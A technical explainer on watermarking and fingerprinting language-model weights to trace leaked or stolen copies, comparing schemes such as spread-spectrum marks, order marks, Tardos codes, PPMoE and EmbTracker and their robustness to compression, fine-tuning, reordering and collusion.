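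Each recipient has a secret key, made up of the positions and shuffles, and the reader identifies the recipient by trying the keys one by one rather than decoding a message. For each of the 50 embeddings, the reader checks whether the key gives a total closer to zero than most random shuffles do. In one setting, an embedding counts as a match if the key's total is among the 20% closest to zero, and the reader names the recipient if at least 30 of the 50 match. If a wrong key has a 20% chance of matching each embedding, independently of the others, it passes about once in 1.4 billion tries. For 100,000 recipients, Guo and colleagues put the chance that any wrong key passes at 0.007%.

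That is reassuring for a list of customers but less so for timestamps. If 100 servers each received a new mark every minute, a year's records would contain about 53 million keys. The reader would have to try them all, with about a 4% chance that at least one wrong key passed. A stricter threshold would reduce that risk but miss more damaged marks. Brown and colleagues' reader decodes the timestamp directly, however many are possible.

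Guo and colleagues used ten benchmarks to test whether the mark affects a model's performance. Llama 3 8B averaged 65.6 without a mark and between 65.6 and 66.1 with one. The results for Phi-3, a smaller model, are harder to interpret. Its score on one reading test fell from 83.1 to about 77.4 with the mark, while its scores on several other tests rose. The marked model's scores are nearly the same for every version of the mark, so these changes seem more likely to come from a difference in how the unmarked model was tested than from the mark itself.

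### What the reader has to hold

All four methods require the suspect model's weights, but they differ in what else the reader needs.

| Method | Size of the mark | Cost of adding it | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 256 bits in the main test | Training with an extra term | Secret matrix |
| Brown and colleagues | 128 bits | 0.1 seconds for one layer | Secret positions and signs |
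| Luan and colleagues | 24 bits | 1.4 to 16 seconds | Original weights and the code's settings |
| Guo and colleagues | One key per recipient, calculated for 100,000 | Solving equations, with no training | Original embeddings and every recipient's key |

The owner already has the original weights, so needing them to read a mark is hardly a problem. Subtracting them before reading a spread-spectrum mark would even help, because it would remove the noise of 1/6 and allow a much fainter mark. But an outside examiner would then need a copy of the unmarked model, which the owner has good reason not to hand over. A spread-spectrum mark read without the originals is better for such an examiner, because its key reveals nothing about the other weights.

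The owner also has to keep the key and the unmarked master weights off the servers that run the model. If a server marked the weights itself, an intruder there could copy them before the mark was added. A separate, better protected machine should therefore add the mark before the weights reach the server.

Secrecy alone does not stop false claims about a mark. In the four-weight example, anyone who sees the weights can choose signs that make the total positive or negative. With 100,000 weights, a dishonest owner could find a "key" that yields almost any message from an unmarked model. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, address this by putting a secret key through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result is both the watermark and the rule for selecting the weights that carry it, so a forger cannot work backwards from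 a desired message to a key. An owner could get similar protection for a spread-spectrum mark by generating the positions and signs from a short key and lodging a hash of that key with a third party before releasing any copies.

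## Does the mark survive changes to the stolen weights?

Whoever ends up with stolen weights will probably change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular job. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning sets the less useful weights to zero, and merging averages the weights of related models. People also make these changes to legitimate models, for reasons unrelated to watermarks. A mark that survives such ordinary changes may still be easy to remove deliberately, because someone who knows how it works can choose the change that damages it most.

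The thief that Brown and colleagues describe may badly damage the mark without trying to remove it. To smuggle the weights out, this thief compresses them about 14-fold or more and then repairs them with up to a billion tokens of training, which is a larger change than most legitimate users make to a model.

### Fine-tuning one marked layer

The spread-spectrum mark starts with a wide margin because its signal is six times as strong as the noise from the original weights. The error-correcting code can fix about seven wrong bits, and errors reach that limit only when the signal falls to about 2.2 times the noise.

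Brown and colleagues marked one feed-forward matrix and fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens of example questions and answers. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, which set the size of each training step. The bit error rate stayed below 3%, the signal barely weakened, and the decoder recovered the whole payload.

The decoder succeeded, so the true rate must have been well below 3%. If the signal started near 6 and hardly moved, probably few or no bits were wrong.

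However, the test was mild. The training text was 1.2 million tokens, about the length of ten novels, while the repair training in the compression experiment was about 830 times as long. Brown and colleagues do not report marking a model, compressing it with their own method, repairing it and then looking for the mark. They also did not test deliberate removal. Their result supports the claim that a mark survives light fine-tuning, but it does not show that the mark would survive the theft they describe.

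### An estimate for compression

A rough calculation can fill part of this gap. It is an idealised estimate, not a measurement. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution and the thief uses the best compression that theory allows. At $b$ bits per weight, the compressed copy then loses a fraction $D = 2^{-2b}$ of the weights' variance. The signal shrinks by a factor of $1-D$, but the noise also shrinks, by $\sqrt{1-D}$. The ratio between them becomes

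$$6\sqrt{1 - 2^{-2b}}$$

The owner can also subtract a suitably scaled copy of the original weights before reading the mark. This removes the noise that comes from the weights themselves and leaves only the compression error.

| Bits per weight | Compression | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong bits expected out of 511 | Ratio after subtracting the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 5.8 | Practically none | 24 |
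| 1.15 | 14-fold | 5.4 | Practically none | 12 |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 4.5 | 0.002 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 160-fold | 2.2 | 8 | 2.3 |

Compression to 1.15 bits per weight, the level of Brown and colleagues' best-supported result, barely damages the mark, because each of the mark's bits is spread over so many weights that errors in individual weights largely cancel out. At 0.1 bits per weight, about eight of the mark's bits would be wrong before any retraining, and the decoder would recover the payload a little less than half the time. An owner worried about compression this extreme could use the stronger code of the same length, which corrects 55 errors.

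Real compression does more damage than the theoretical minimum, so the true ratios would be lower. The estimate also assumes the mark is spread thinly across the weights. If the owner put it in a few thousand weights and changed each a lot, a compressor might treat those weights differently from the rest.

### An estimate for retraining

The effect of retraining is harder to estimate, because it depends on the direction in which the weights move. If they moved at random, each would have to move by about 2.5 times the typical size of a weight before the ratio fell from 6 to 2.2, and by then little of what the model had learned would be left. The same arithmetic applies if a thief adds random noise to hide the mark.

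But a change aimed exactly against the mark could be far smaller. In a layer of ten million weights, the mark accounts for about 0.23% of the sum of the squared weights, so undoing it means moving the layer by only about 5% of its overall length. A thief who does not know the secret positions and signs cannot aim that precisely. Training does not use them either, but it adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. If the mark slightly worsens those predictions, a long enough training run may gradually remove it.

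Brown and colleagues' gradient correction is meant to prevent this, but they compute the gradient for the intact model. A model compressed to about one bit per weight makes different errors, and training it to repair them pushes the weights in different directions. It is not known whether a billion tokens of such training would remove the mark.

### Ordinary changes to other marks

Other schemes have faced longer or harsher tests. Luan and colleagues, who store an identifier in the order of a model's parts, tested six models with up to 8 billion weights. They quantised the weights to as few as 2 bits, pruned up to 70% of them, and fine-tuned on up to 100 million tokens. In 78 combinations of model and change, they found only one damaged slot, after the longest fine-tuning run, and the code could correct it. By that point the models had become so much worse that they were no longer useful.

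A mark stored in the order of the neurons is robust to changes in the weights, because the owner only has to recognise each neuron to read it, and each neuron has thousands of weights to recognise it by. The test is limited because Luan and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of adjustments. Repair training after heavy compression would probably change the weights more freely.

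In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) mainly test their watermark against full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Their scheme is for open models that pass through many contributors, each of whom adds a mark without erasing earlier ones. Like the spread-spectrum mark, it reads each bit by adding up many weights with secret signs and checking whether the total is positive. It places the marks in weights that matter to the model and seem likely to stay stable, and repeats each part of the 32-bit message in several matrices.

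Zhang and colleagues put three small models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, through three rounds of full fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical text. They added a mark at the start and another after each round. All four marks could be read without any wrong bits at every stage. They also tested two earlier schemes, ELLMark and EmMark, the same way on the smallest model. ELLMark had between 6% and 25% of its bits wrong after later rounds of training. EmMark's error rate was often close to 50%, the rate expected from an unmarked model.

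They then increased the learning rate until their own mark began to fail:

| Learning rate | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 78% |

At a rate of 0.001, the highest that Brown and colleagues used, Zhang and colleagues' mark had 19% of its bits wrong, compared with under 3% for the spread-spectrum mark. The models and training runs were too different to rank the two schemes, but the comparison shows how much a robustness figure depends on the training used in the test. On the largest model, the marks also stayed intact after 8-bit quantisation and after the random removal of 40% of the weights. After 4-bit quantisation, each mark still had more than 90% of its bits right. When 60% of the weights were removed, the worst mark had 84% right.

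Zhang and colleagues accept a mark if at least 75% of its bits match, so even the result at the highest learning rate would pass. This threshold is too low for tracing a leak. Random bits match at least 24 of a mark's 32 bits about once in 290 tries, which is consistent with the one false match in their 200 tests with wrong keys. An owner who checked a leaked model against 100 recipients would have about a 30% chance of at least one false match. A longer message would solve this. Zhang and colleagues embedded and read 512 bits without error, but they do not report how well a message of that length withstands damage.

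Guo and colleagues' scheme, which ties a separate key for each recipient to an invariant of the model, also did well in most tests. They detected the mark every time after quantising the model to 8 or 4 bits, except in the version for many recipients on Gemma-2B, where detection fell to 84% at 4 bits. Detection stayed close to 100% when they pruned 10% of the model. Pruning 30% or more reduced the model's accuracy so much that they considered lower detection unimportant.

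Their 99.96% success rate for fine-tuning needs more caution, because they calculated it rather than counting successes. They fine-tuned models on up to 100,000 examples and found that most marked positions still matched their key. They then assumed that each of the 50 positions has an 80% chance of matching, independently of the others, and calculated how often at least 30 would match. But all 50 positions rely on the same invariant, so if training alters it, many of them may fail together, and the true success rate would be lower. For Gemma-2B, they assumed a 70% chance, used a slightly looser threshold, and calculated a success rate of 98.77%.

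None of these tests covered merging with a differently trained model, although Luan and colleagues concede that it might disrupt their mark. For a spread-spectrum mark, averaging the stolen model with one unmarked relative would halve the signal to about 3 and leave less than one wrong bit on average. Averaging it with three unmarked relatives would reduce the signal to 1.5 and produce about 34 wrong bits, too many for Brown and colleagues' code to correct but not for the stronger one. But a thief may have no unmarked relatives of a private model. Versions fine-tuned from the stolen copy all contain the same mark, so averaging them would not weaken it.

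### Moving the marked weights

A thief can also change the weights without changing the model's answers. These function-preserving transformations are a serious problem for any mark that the owner reads at fixed positions. In the earlier example, the marked weights were 4, −3, 1 and 3, and their secret signs were +, −, − and +. The signed total was 9, which the owner read as a 1. If the thief swaps the first two weights, the total becomes −3 − 4 − 1 + 3 = −5, and the owner reads a 0. In a real layer, reordering the neurons puts unrelated weights in the marked positions. About half of the bits are then wrong, which is too many for any error-correcting code to recover the message.

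According to Guo and colleagues, none of the earlier weight marks they reviewed, including Uchida and colleagues' mark, effectively withstands the removal attacks that one research group described in two 2023 papers. One of those papers covers changes to neurons that leave the network's function intact.

Reordering does not erase a spread-spectrum mark, though, because the marked values are still in the model. Putting the weights back in their old places restores the total of 9. An owner who kept the original weights can do this by matching each neuron in the suspect model to the most similar one in the original. Luan and colleagues developed their matching method for a different mark, but it would work here too. They first divide each row by its length, which cancels any rescaling. In ten trials on every slot of every model, they rescaled the weights and multiplied the query and key weights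 by invertible matrices, and the matching still found the correct order every time.

Realignment does not protect Luan and colleagues' own mark against reordering, because the order of the parts encodes the identifier and a new order overwrites it. Their code tolerates some reordering. In Llama 3.2 1B, it recovered the identifier in all two million trials in which they shuffled 32 of the 33 slots at random, but not when they shuffled all 33. None of the shuffled models matched a different valid identifier, so the attack removed the mark without incriminating anyone else.

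Luan and colleagues take the 32-slot result as a sign of robustness. It is reassuring about accidental damage, but a thief who knows the scheme has no reason to leave even one slot intact. Reordering takes the thief almost no effort and does not make the model worse. An order mark therefore offers little protection against deliberate removal, however well it withstands training and compression. The owner could still recognise the model as theirs, because its neurons would match the original's, but could not tell which copy it was.

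The matching method used by Luan and colleagues may also need an extension. It finds the order of the attention heads by comparing value weights, because changes to the query and key weights do not affect them. But a thief could also transform the value weights and change the output weights to match, which their tests did not include. An owner could instead compare the product of the value and output weights, which this transformation leaves unchanged.

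Guo and colleagues state that their scheme resists reordering, rescaling and multiplication by invertible matrices. Their main robustness experiments test pruning, quantisation, fine-tuning and the averaging of several recipients' copies, so the claim about the first three changes rests on the scheme's design. To handle reordering, the scheme compares each token's embedding with the original and restores the order before reading the mark.

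Zhang and colleagues did not test function-preserving transformations. Their mark sits at fixed positions, so reordering should make it unreadable until someone realigns the model. This conflicts with one of the scheme's main attractions, that contributors can check their marks without the original model. Similarly, an outside examiner can read a spread-spectrum mark in an undisturbed copy with only the key, but needs the original weights or the owner's help if the thief has rearranged the model.

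### Reading a mark through a moving target defence

An owner who rotates the weights every day makes the same kind of change as the thief, and can accidentally make the mark unreadable. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the two defences do not interfere with each other because the rotation changes only the attention weights and the mark is in a feed-forward matrix. But a moving target defence that does not change the feed-forward layers protects only part of the model. An owner who extends the defence to those layers, or puts marks in the attention weights, has to be able to undo the transformation to read the mark.

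The owner could keep a record of the transformations by generating each one from a secret seed, the server's number and the date, then recreating it when needed. With 100 servers and daily changes, there would be 36,500 transformations to try in a year. The owner could try each one and look for a valid message, using the 319 message bits that are always zero to rule out false readings. The seed would have to stay as secret as the transformations themselves.

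If the thief has used canonicalisation to join pieces from different days, a record is not enough, because the attention weights are in the thief's standard form and not in any arrangement that the owner recorded. But the owner still has the original, and can calculate which matrix turns its query weights into the suspect ones. For a head with 128-number queries in a model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, the matrix has at most 16,384 unknown numbers, and the owner has 524,288 query weights to calculate them from. Small errors from compression and training should therefore largely average out. The fit would absorb only about 3% of the energy (sum of squares) of a mark in those weights.

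A rotation applied throughout the model would be harder to undo by pairing neurons, because it mixes the numbers that the owner wants to compare. But the owner knows which embedding belongs to which token, and can instead calculate the rotation by comparing the original embeddings with the suspect ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on a marked model after compression and retraining.

The simplest arrangement is to mark the original weights before applying that day's transformation. Once the owner has realigned a copy, the same key positions apply whichever day it comes from. If the owner marked each transformed version instead, the positions would refer to that day's arrangement, and the owner would have to identify the day before reading the mark.

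A random daily shuffle of the neurons would overwrite an order mark, so the owner would have to use the shuffle itself as the mark. Luan and colleagues propose something close to this, in which the identifier is replaced periodically. Each new identifier would give the parts a new order, so pieces from different weeks would not fit together directly. A thief could still match them up much as the owner does, but would need some other common reference because the original weights are not available.

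### Could a mark be impossible to remove?

Any mark can be removed under some circumstances. A thief who also had the unmarked original could use that instead. One with enough data and computing power could train a new, unmarked model on the stolen model's answers. Any proof that a mark can't be removed therefore depends on the thief lacking something, such as the secret key, the original weights or the resources to train a replacement. The proof must also limit how much worse the model may become, because replacing the weights with random ones would remove any mark but leave the model useless.

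Luan and colleagues prove that their code recovers the identifier as long as damage to the mark stays within the code's limit. The proof does not show that this limit is hard to exceed, and a thief can exceed it with only a few more shuffles. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only function-preserving transformations and that attacks designed around the details of the scheme may succeed.

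The secret positions and signs of a spread-spectrum mark give it some protection. A thief who does not know them can add a second mark with a different key, but this only adds a little noise. Zhang and colleagues found the same with their related scheme, in which 12 marks remained readable in one model. Blind changes large enough to remove the mark also damage the model too much. This suggests that the mark is robust but does not prove it, because a cleverer method might find the mark from some statistical trace.

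*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), lists durable watermarks among the unsolved problems. The failures it describes in most detail involve watermarks in a model's text output, which can become undetectable after the model is quantised, fine-tuned, merged or pruned. The review is more favourable about watermarks in the weights, and describes one spread-spectrum method, which Brown and colleagues build on, as significantly robust to removal. But it adds, citing a 2024 paper by Christ and colleagues, that such methods remain vulnerable to distillation and to tampering that combines several kinds of change.

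There is also little practical experience with these marks. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origin. There is no standard benchmark for realistic combinations of changes, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning.

That gap matters a great deal for weight theft, because Brown and colleagues' thief has to combine changes. In a fair test, researchers would mark every layer of a model, compress it to about one bit per weight, repair it with a billion tokens of training and rearrange its neurons. The owner would then realign the result with the original and try to read the mark. Brown and colleagues have already done the compression and repair on a model with 1.5 billion weights, so an academic laboratory should be able to run the full test.

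## Can the mark show which copy leaked?

If every copy of a model carries the same mark, finding the mark proves only that the model is the owner's. To trace a leak, the owner has to mark each copy with a different number and record where each one went. Ten bits can take 1,024 values, which is enough to number 1,000 copies. Copy 417, for example, gets the number 0110100001.

Ten bits alone would be a poor basis for an accusation. A bit could be misread, and applying the key to an unmarked model also yields ten bits, with 1,000 of the 1,024 possible results assigned to a holder. The owner therefore uses the rest of the payload to guard against errors. If each copy carries a random 128-bit number instead, random bits have less than one chance in $10^{35}$ of matching any of the 1,000 copies.

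### What the number refers to

For licensed recipients, the register lists each customer and delivery date. Each of the owner's servers needs a new number every time it loads the weights, and the register records the server and the time. The security team can then trace a leaked copy to a period as well as a server. If server 12 loaded that copy on 3 March and replaced it on 10 March, the copying took place during that week, and the team knows which access records to examine first.

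In both cases the mark identifies which copy leaked but not who leaked it. Dozens of employees and contractors may have access to a recipient's copy, or an outsider may have broken into the recipient's network and stolen it. The recipient could be the thief, a careless customer or another victim.

The mark also can't identify copies that the owner never marked, such as the master copy, its backups and the versions researchers use during training. If the leaked weights match the master exactly, the owner at least knows that an unmarked copy leaked. But if the thief has compressed and retrained the weights, the owner can't tell whether the copy was never marked or the thief removed its mark.

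### When holders combine their copies

Several holders can blur their marks by combining their copies, which is called collusion. Suppose the holders of copies 416, 419 and 421 average their weights. The copies differ only in their marks, so the averaged model should work about as well as any of them. In a spread-spectrum mark, each bit contributes a signal of +1 or −1, and averaging the weights averages these signals too. The first six bits are the same in all three copies. The last four are:

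| | Bit 7 | Bit 8 | Bit 9 | Bit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 416 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Copy 419 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Copy 421 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Bit the owner reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full reading is 0110100001, so the mark points to the holder of copy 417, who had nothing to do with the leak.

Brown and colleagues' error-correcting code would probably prevent this false accusation, but it would not identify the colluders. Its 64 parity bits also vary from copy to copy. The averaged reading would differ from each colluder's codeword in about 17 places, and the code can correct only seven.

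The owner could instead compare the reading with every codeword in the register. Suppose each copy had a random codeword of 1,000 bits and three holders colluded by averaging their copies. The reading would match each colluder's codeword in about 750 places and an innocent holder's in about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the colluders would stand out.

However, instead of averaging their copies, three colluders might be able to choose the value of every bit on which the copies differ, and always keep the value that only one of them has. Each colluder would then match the leaked copy on half the bits, made up of the quarter where all three agree and the quarter where that colluder differs from the other two. An innocent holder would also match on half, so the comparison would no longer identify the colluders.

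### Tardos codes

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) presents a code that catches at least one colluder with high probability, whatever strategy the colluders use. The code relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can detect and change a bit only if their copies differ there (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011, *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*).

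The owner first draws a secret number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each position $i$ in the code. The draw favours values near 0 and 1, with a probability density proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

and a small cut-off at both ends. Every copy then gets a 1 at position $i$ with probability $p_i$ and otherwise a 0. At some positions nearly all copies have the same bit, while at others they are evenly split.

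When a copy leaks, the owner gives every holder a score at each position. If the leaked copy has a 1 there, the score is

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}} \ \text{ for a holder with a 1,} \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}} \ \text{ for a holder with a 0.}$$

Sharing a rare value with the leaked copy is therefore much more suspicious than sharing a common one:

| Chance that a copy got a 1 | Score of a holder with a 1 | Score of a holder with a 0 |
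|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 | −0.33 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3 |

Tardos ignored positions where the leaked copy has a 0. Laarhoven and de Weger analyse a later version that counts them too, with the signs of the scores reversed. The owner adds up each holder's scores and accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

Keeping the odd value now backfires. At a position where only one copy in 100 has a 1, the colluders put that rare 1 into the leaked copy, and the one who supplied it gains almost ten points. They cannot use this trick only at the evenly split positions, because they do not know which ones those are.

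### Why the length grows with the square

An innocent holder's scores average zero at every position. In the first row of the table, for instance, a 10% chance of +3 balances a 90% chance of −0.33. Over $m$ positions the total still drifts by chance, typically by about $\sqrt{m}$. The colluders' combined score, by contrast, rises steadily, by about $2/\pi$ (0.64) per position for large coalitions in the later version. With $c$ colluders, the average share is $2m/(\pi c)$. To separate the guilty from the innocent, this share has to exceed chance drift by some factor $z$:

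$$\frac{2m}{\pi c} \geq z\sqrt{m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \geq \frac{\pi^2}{4}\,c^2 z^2$$

Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's share of the suspicion, so the code must be four times as long. If the owner accepts a chance $\varepsilon$ of accusing any particular innocent holder, $z^2$ is roughly $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and the required length is about $4.93\,c^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Laarhoven and de Weger prove that this length is sufficient for large coalitions.

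Tardos's original proof used a much larger constant. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and up to three colluders, and the owner accepts a one-in-a-million error for each innocent holder, or about one in 1,000 for all of them together. As Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, state the formula, the length is

$$m = 100\,c^2 \left\lceil \ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil = 100 \times 9 \times 14 = 12{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

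where the brackets mean rounding up. Later proofs reduced the constant, and the table applies each one to the same case without the rounding.

| Result | Constant | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter proof for the original scoring | 85 | 10,569 |
| Scoring that also counts zeros | 23.79 | 2,958 |
| The same scoring, large coalitions only | 4.93 | 614 |
| Minimum for any code, large coalitions only | 2 | 249 |

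The last two rows are only indications, since three colluders are not a large coalition. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives the minimum of 2 and adds that nobody knew of a practical code that reached it. The 12,600 bits may also lack a proof for three colluders. Škorić and colleagues report that Tardos's proof covers seven or more colluders, while Laarhoven and de Weger report that it covers two or more. The proofs behind the constants 85 and 23.79 cover two or more, so an owner can rely on about 3,000 bits if the marking assumption holds.

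Škorić and colleagues also found that the code can be less than half as long as Tardos's if the owner accepts a higher chance of catching nobody. They had films and music in mind, where a distributor can collect evidence from several leaks over time. The owner of a stolen model may have only one leak to examine, and failing to identify anyone would do them more harm.

### Long codes in weights

A long mark is easier to fit in weights than in a film. Škorić and colleagues estimate that a typical video watermark holds about seven bits per minute, so 12,600 bits would need 30 hours of film. Brown and colleagues' mark puts 640 bits in one layer. At that density, 12,600 bits would need 20 layers, and 2,958 bits would need five. Averaging three copies cuts the signal to a third wherever the copies disagree. In Brown and colleagues' design, the remaining signal would be twice the noise, so the owner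 would misread about 2% of those bits, or fewer after subtracting the original weights.

The marking assumption is harder to satisfy. A spread-spectrum mark spreads every bit across all the weights that the owner secretly chose. The other weights are the same in every copy, so two holders can find the chosen ones by comparing their copies. Damaging those weights affects every bit, including the bits on which their copies agree, and Tardos's guarantee does not cover this case.

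Guo and colleagues, who tie each recipient's mark to an invariant of the model, designed their multi-user version with this problem in mind. Each recipient's mark goes in a different set of places, and the owner adds noise to the unmarked places so that the marked ones do not stand out. To limit harm to the model, they rotate the embeddings, set some of the resulting numbers to a typical positive or negative value, and then reverse the rotation. This leaves the overall size of each embedding almost unchanged.

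In their test, one to eight recipients averaged their copies, and the researchers tried each colluder's key on the result. With the best settings reported for Llama 3 8B, they could detect all eight colluders. The number they could detect varied with the model and settings, and tracing became harder as the group grew. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme can handle only a limited number of colluders. The test did not include colluders who compare copies and change only the weights that differ.

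Giving each copy a different function-preserving transformation would also make it harder for colluders to average their copies. Suppose one copy of a toy model multiplies its input by 12 and then by 1, and another multiplies it by 1 and then by 12. Both multiply the input by 12 overall, but averaging their weights gives 6.5 and 6.5, which multiply it by about 42. The colluders would first have to put their copies into the same arrangement, which canonicalisation might allow.

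### One intruder with several copies

One person with several marked copies can carry out a collusion attack alone. In the theory of these codes a "user" is a marked copy, so Laarhoven and de Weger count someone who holds three copies as three users. An intruder on a company's network could collect differently marked copies from several servers, or from one server before and after a reload. Changing the marks often helps the owner work out when a theft happened, but it also gives a patient intruder more versions to compare.

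When the connection to the outside is slow, stealing several copies takes longer and is more likely to be noticed. In Brown and colleagues' text-only case, sending three compressed copies instead of one would take 564 days instead of 188, and the chance of escaping notice would fall from 83% to 57%. But if the service also sends images, three copies take only 11 days. An intruder who can combine the copies inside the network needs to send out only the result.

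### Adapters that spell a licensee's name

The schemes so far were designed for ordinary language models or for neural networks in general. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) propose PPMoE, a scheme for mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a large number of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. PPMoE writes a licensee's identity into the router's choices.

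In the standard version, each licensee has a codeword of 16 symbols, each a number from 0 to 3. The owner trains 64 adapters, one for every combination of position and symbol. An adapter is a small set of corrections to the model's attention weights. To make a copy for a licensee whose codeword begins 2, 0, 3, the owner adds the adapter for "2 in position one", the adapter for "0 in position two" and so on, 16 in all. The 64 adapters allow about 4.3 billion different copies.

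Each position also has a secret trigger, an unusual string of characters. When a prompt starts with the trigger, the adapter steers the router towards one of four experts reserved for that position, and the choice of expert reveals the symbol. Liu and colleagues trained each adapter to have little effect without its trigger and to work alongside the others. When they left out the training for working alongside the others, they recovered only 25 of 50 codewords in full.

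The owner trains the adapters only once. On one A100 chip, this took 1.3 hours for OLMoE, the smallest model, and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Making a copy for a new licensee then took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with about 7 to 31 billion weights: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Moonlight, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. They can read a copy in three ways:

- With access to the running model, they enter the triggers and watch which experts the router chooses.
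- With the weights, they subtract the original and calculate how much of each adapter is present.
- With only the model's answers, they build candidate copies from their own adapters and look for the one most likely to give those answers.

Both white-box methods, which use the weights or the router's choices, read every symbol correctly in 50 copies of each model. They also identified every copy in trials with up to 10,000 licensees. The black-box method, which uses only the model's answers, read at least 98.8% of the symbols correctly in every setting, using text alone and 128 queries per copy. It recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full (97.5%), which is a better guide to how often it would identify the right copy. When the service also reported the probability of every possible next token, the method recovered 239 of 240 with 256 queries per copy. None of the unmarked original models gave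 a false match.

On average, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy, but two models lost more on particular tests. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7 to 38.3 on a reading test, and Moonlight from 55.8 to 49.9 on a programming test. Liu and colleagues call the effect on performance negligible, which is too generous for these two models. A customer who pays for the best available model might object to losses of this size.

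### How well PPMoE resists removal

The reading from the router is the easiest to disrupt. After Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, it got only 69–77% of the symbols right, while the models predicted text almost as well as before. This was still enough to identify at least 90% of copies among 10,000 licensees. With half of the experts removed, the figure ranged from 12% to 73%, depending on the model. The reading from the weights remained perfect in all these tests because the adapters are in the attention layers, which removing experts does not change. It also remained accurate after the researchers applied function-preserving transformations and realigned the result with the original.

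Ordinary further training did little damage to the mark. After 300 steps, the router reading was at least 98% correct and the black-box reading 100%. Attempts to train the mark away by guessing the triggers also failed. But the 300-step run used only two examples per step, 600 in all, and the researchers left the experts unchanged. This is a far milder test than the billion tokens of repair training in Brown and colleagues' compression experiment.

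The mark held up well when the weights were compressed to 4 bits each. At 2 bits, the weight reading was still perfect with two compression methods, but it fell to between 2% and 34% with a third, which rotates the weights before rounding them. Liu and colleagues discount failures at 2 bits because the models had become useless, but a thief might repair such a model, and nobody has tested whether PPMoE's mark would be readable afterwards.

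The scheme also requires the original weights to stay secret. The five test models are public, so an owner would need to start from a private model to get this protection.

### How many licensees can collude?

Liu and colleagues tested collusion by averaging the weights of 2 to 100 copies. The table gives the largest groups in which they identified every colluder in every trial, followed by the largest in which they identified at least one.

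| Code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

It may seem surprising that 16 symbols, or 32 bits, can expose eight colluders when a Tardos code needs thousands of bits for three. The difference lies in what the colluders are free to do. If eight licensees average their copies, the weights reveal that, say, three of them had a 2 in the first position and five had a 0. The owner then looks for a group whose codewords produce these counts at every position. With $n$ licensees, $c$ colluders, $q$ symbols and $k$ positions, there can be a different set of counts for every possible group only if

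$$\binom{n}{c} \leq \binom{c+q-1}{q-1}^{k}$$

The left side is the number of possible groups, and the right side is the number of possible sets of counts. Three colluders among 1,000 licensees can form about 166 million groups, and four symbols allow 20 possible counts per position, so the mark needs at least seven positions. With more licensees, more groups share the same counts, and the owner names no one if the evidence is ambiguous.

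This method depends on the colluders averaging their copies equally. If they weighted the copies unequally or took different parts from different copies, the owner would not get these simple counts. Tardos's proof covers any choice the colluders make under the marking assumption. PPMoE draws random codewords his way but uses far too few symbols for his guarantee to hold. Liu and colleagues had access to the model weights in every collusion test, so the limits in the table do not apply when the owner can see only a model's answers.

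### Marking copies during joint training

A model can leak before its training is finished. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. A central server sends the current model to each participant, or client, which trains it on private data, and the server then combines the changes. This process repeats over many rounds, and in each one every client receives a working copy that it could leak.

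*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks these copies with a different trigger fingerprint, a secret prompt and response, for each client. The server first trains the embedding of a single word so that the model gives a fixed response whenever the word appears. For Llama 2 7B, this changes 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. The server then moves the trained embedding to a different word in each client's copy, for example the 500th word in the vocabulary for one client and the 9,000th for another. The server doesn't need a separate training run for each client, and the clients' own training leaves the embeddings unchanged.

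If a suspect model appears, the server tries every client's word to see which one produces the response. Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests with ten clients on 11 datasets of text and images. The right word produced the response between 95.2% and 100% of the time. In the two datasets where they tracked other clients' words, those words produced it less than 10% of the time. Accuracy on the models' main tasks usually changed by no more than one or two points. The marks mostly remained readable after further training, after storage at lower precision and after removing up to 30% of the weights. When a client added a second mark of the same kind, the first still worked 98.4% of the time.

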